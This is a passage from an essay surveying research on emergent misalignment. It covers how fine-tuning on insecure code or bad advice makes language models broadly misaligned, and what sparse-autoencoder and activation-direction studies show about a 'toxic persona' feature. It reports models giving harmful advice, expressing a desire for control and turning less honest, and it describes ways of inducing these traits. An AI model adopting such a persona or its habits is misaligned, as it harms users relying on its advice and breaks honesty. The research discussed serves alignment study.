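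Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when they fine-tuned the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code written for users who had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. They suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. It also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns such a model into a helpful assistant.

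Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, much as Olshausen and Field's templates break up an image. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

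Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters from text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. The same thing happened when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

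The change was also easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave almost no misaligned answers, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that fine-tuning weakens some features as well as strengthening others, and that reactivating some of the weakened ones can realign the model.

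### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If models had one compact concept of bad conduct, different kinds of bad training should change them in the same way. Researchers can estimate a misalignment direction by subtracting a model's average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different data had misalignment directions whose cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8.

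Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the match extends to the parts that do the computation. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much each pushed the model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, whereas three random sets of five heads would almost never have even one in common.

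Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent in the finance copy and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports copy, but only from 39 to 23 per cent in the medical copy. The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies.

This is convergence in a weak sense, because all three copies started from the same trained network. If that network already used certain heads to set the tone of its advice, any training on bad advice would probably change those heads. We can infer little from the result about whether two separately trained networks would represent bad conduct in the same way.

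Even within one original model, the shared direction depends on the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from copies of two larger models fine-tuned on a wider range of data:

| Training data compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
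| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" included a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Such a taste is odd but not immoral, yet training on the unpopular tastes produced nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. Rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, changed the direction more than switching to unpopular tastes did. The direction therefore seems to reflect the format of the conversation at least as much as the moral quality of the answers.

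Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo copy trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in the copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent. If both directions represented a single concept of badness, removing either should have reduced misaligned answers.

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. The closer a question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's representations, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (a correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness). Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to a general evil persona. This is a good argument against a persona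 that is equally active on every question, but a persona might still become more active when a question resembles the training data.

The effect may also be less stable than the early experiments suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment.

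### A concept from the world or from human text

One reading of these results is that language models learn a compact concept of moral good and bad. Flawed code, or even just a score, can change a model's answers about marriage and politics. Li and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues have argued that it is easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to confine its bad conduct to one task. Both findings would make sense if many kinds of bad conduct depended on a few shared variables inside the model.

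But the evidence doesn't point to a single moral variable. Several of the ten features that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues identified relate to sarcasm or satire. The kind of misconduct also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

On the other reading, models inherit these associations from human writing. The toxic persona feature responds to the speech of characters that people wrote. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of text directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI systems made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved ones reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these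 effects but didn't remove them.

Both readings could be right, since a concept can be compact and also come from text. But to be a natural abstraction, the concept would also have to be one that many minds would form without human text. The best candidate is probably whether an adviser means well, which is narrower than good and evil. Betley and colleagues' results suggest that the model tracks this. It is a fact about the adviser that many separate acts can reveal, and it matters to any creature that has to deal with others. Like a belief, it comes close to being a natural latent.

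Morality in general is a less likely candidate, because cultures disagree about what belongs in it. One could study this by training models on separate bodies of writing, such as classical Chinese and modern English texts, then fine-tuning each one to break promises. If both models also became cruel but only one became disrespectful to elders, that would suggest that the link between breaking promises and cruelty is widely shared, while the link to disrespect for elders belongs to a particular tradition. The experiment still wouldn't show what a mind would learn without any human text.

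### Knowing a value without acting on it

Emergent misalignment also shows that a model's behaviour can change while its concepts stay largely in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B's activations that made its answers more honest. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56 to 46 per cent.

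Adding the original honesty direction to the misaligned model's activations raised its honesty score to between 75 and 79 per cent, depending on the method, which was higher than before the fine-tuning. The model could evidently still use this direction, even though fine-tuning had made its answers less honest. Its other behaviour recovered only partly, with 21 to 24 per cent of answers still misaligned, so the fine-tuning had changed more than its honesty.

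This is encouraging for alignment, because engineers may be able to restore good behavior using concepts a model already has. But researchers could make a model behave better by subtracting the toxic persona feature or worse by adding it. Even if every capable AI system learned the same concept of honesty, each system's training would still determine whether it told the truth.
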